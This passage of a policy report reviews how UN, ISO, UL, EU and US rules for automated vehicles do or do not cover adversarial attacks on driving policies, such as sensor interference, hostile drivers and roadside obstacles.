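Regulation 155 comes closest to covering observation attacks. Its list of threats includes interference with sensors, and manufacturers have to show how they deal with the threats that apply to their vehicles. The tests check whether the protection works, for example by checking whether an intruder can alter messages inside the car. They don't have to measure how the driving policy behaves if the intruder succeeds. An adversarial vehicle falls outside the regulation's usual scope because it doesn't break into any system.

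Under ISO/SAE 21434, developers rate how much harm an attack could do and how feasible it would be, for instance by the time, expertise and equipment it needs. A developer could reasonably give a white-box attack through hacked cameras a low feasibility rating and a cardboard box beside the road a very high one. Such ratings would help in choosing tests, but the standard sets no maximum crash rate for a car under attack.

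A safety case is an organised argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Under the UL 4600 standard, an assessor could challenge a safety case that ignored hostile drivers. The standard lets developers choose their evidence, so two companies could test against attackers of very different strength and both present a complete case.

#### The new UN regulation

A UN forum adopted the first global rules for fully automated driving on 24 June 2026, according to The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026). The rules have two versions because countries belong to different treaties. UN Regulation 185 is for countries that approve vehicles before sale, while Global Technical Regulation 26 is for countries in a treaty that includes the United States. Regulation 185 covers cars, buses, lorries and some lighter vehicles,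 according to GlobalAutoRegs.

Reports differ on when the rules take effect. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) gives a start date about a month after the vote, but an AI-generated summary accompanying The Straits Times' report gives January 2027. The later date fits Regulation 185 better, because countries normally have six months to object to a new UN regulation. According to a United Nations notice (2026), the regulation won't apply in countries that object or say in time that they don't intend to apply it from that date.

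Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's analysis of the January draft, quotes the requirement that the system's driving "shall not cause a collision". The draft also required the car to detect and respond to relevant objects and events, and to reduce the severity of crashes it couldn't avoid, but it set no numerical performance limits. A UN forum report included in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026) describes the drafts as relying more on safety management, a safety case and monitoring than on strict tests with pass marks.

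These requirements leave room for disagreement about crashes that a hostile driver provokes but a better driving policy might have avoided. Draft guidance summarised by GlobalAutoRegs says that the system must be at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver, and that manufacturers should explain how they apply this standard. An approval authority could ask whether such a driver would have avoided a deliberate cut-in, but the standard would be much harder to apply to false readings inside the car.

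The guidance also partly covers blockage. Another draft, listed by GlobalAutoRegs, deals with a rule against unreasonably disrupting traffic, which could count against a car that stops for boxes beside the road. But working-group papers show that delegates postponed some related questions, including what to do when a car's choice of stopping place may have contributed to a crash. The UK has also suggested considering rules for how a car should perform when it doesn't get the remote help it expects, as happened to Waymo's cars in the San Francisco blackout.

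Japan has proposed a separate review of end-to-end systems because their decisions are hard to inspect and reproduce, and investigators may be unable to find the cause of a crash. For the same reasons, a backdoor or a weakness to noise chosen by an attacker could go unnoticed. A Dutch proposal would instead regulate AI by checking how companies manage data, testing and updates. Its supporters say this would avoid product-specific AI tests and new approvals for model updates. However, an update can introduce a weakness even at a well-run company, so these checks can't replace testing the updated model. The working group's deadline for draft changes is January 2029.

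#### European and American rules

The European Union's approval rules for fully automated vehicles, published on EUR-Lex, require the manufacturer to document that the driving system is free of unreasonable safety risks in the relevant scenarios throughout its life. Whether the rules cover an attack therefore depends partly on whether the manufacturer and the approval authority treat hostile traffic or falsified sensor readings as a relevant scenario.

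The United States relies on manufacturers to certify that their own vehicles meet federal safety standards. Most of these standards predate driverless cars. NHTSA's *Technical Translation Research* (2025) describes a review of 81 federal standards to see how they apply to new designs, including vehicles with automated driving. The regulator was still asking for comments on the results in December 2025.

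The new global regulation doesn't automatically change American law. NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026) explains that each treaty country is expected to begin its own process for adopting all or part of such a regulation. A country that decides it can't do so gives the UN forum its reasons in writing.

NHTSA is also updating its voluntary guidance on automated driving. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the agency began asking for comments on 31 July 2026 and plans to accept them for a year. The 15 possible chapters include safety cases, remote assistance and advanced methods of testing, but none is specifically about security. NHTSA's 2022 cybersecurity guidance recommends that manufacturers consider manipulated sensor signals, including altered road signs and blinded cameras. That guidance is voluntary too, so an American manufacturer can deploy a learned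 driving policy without showing the federal regulator how it performs under attack.
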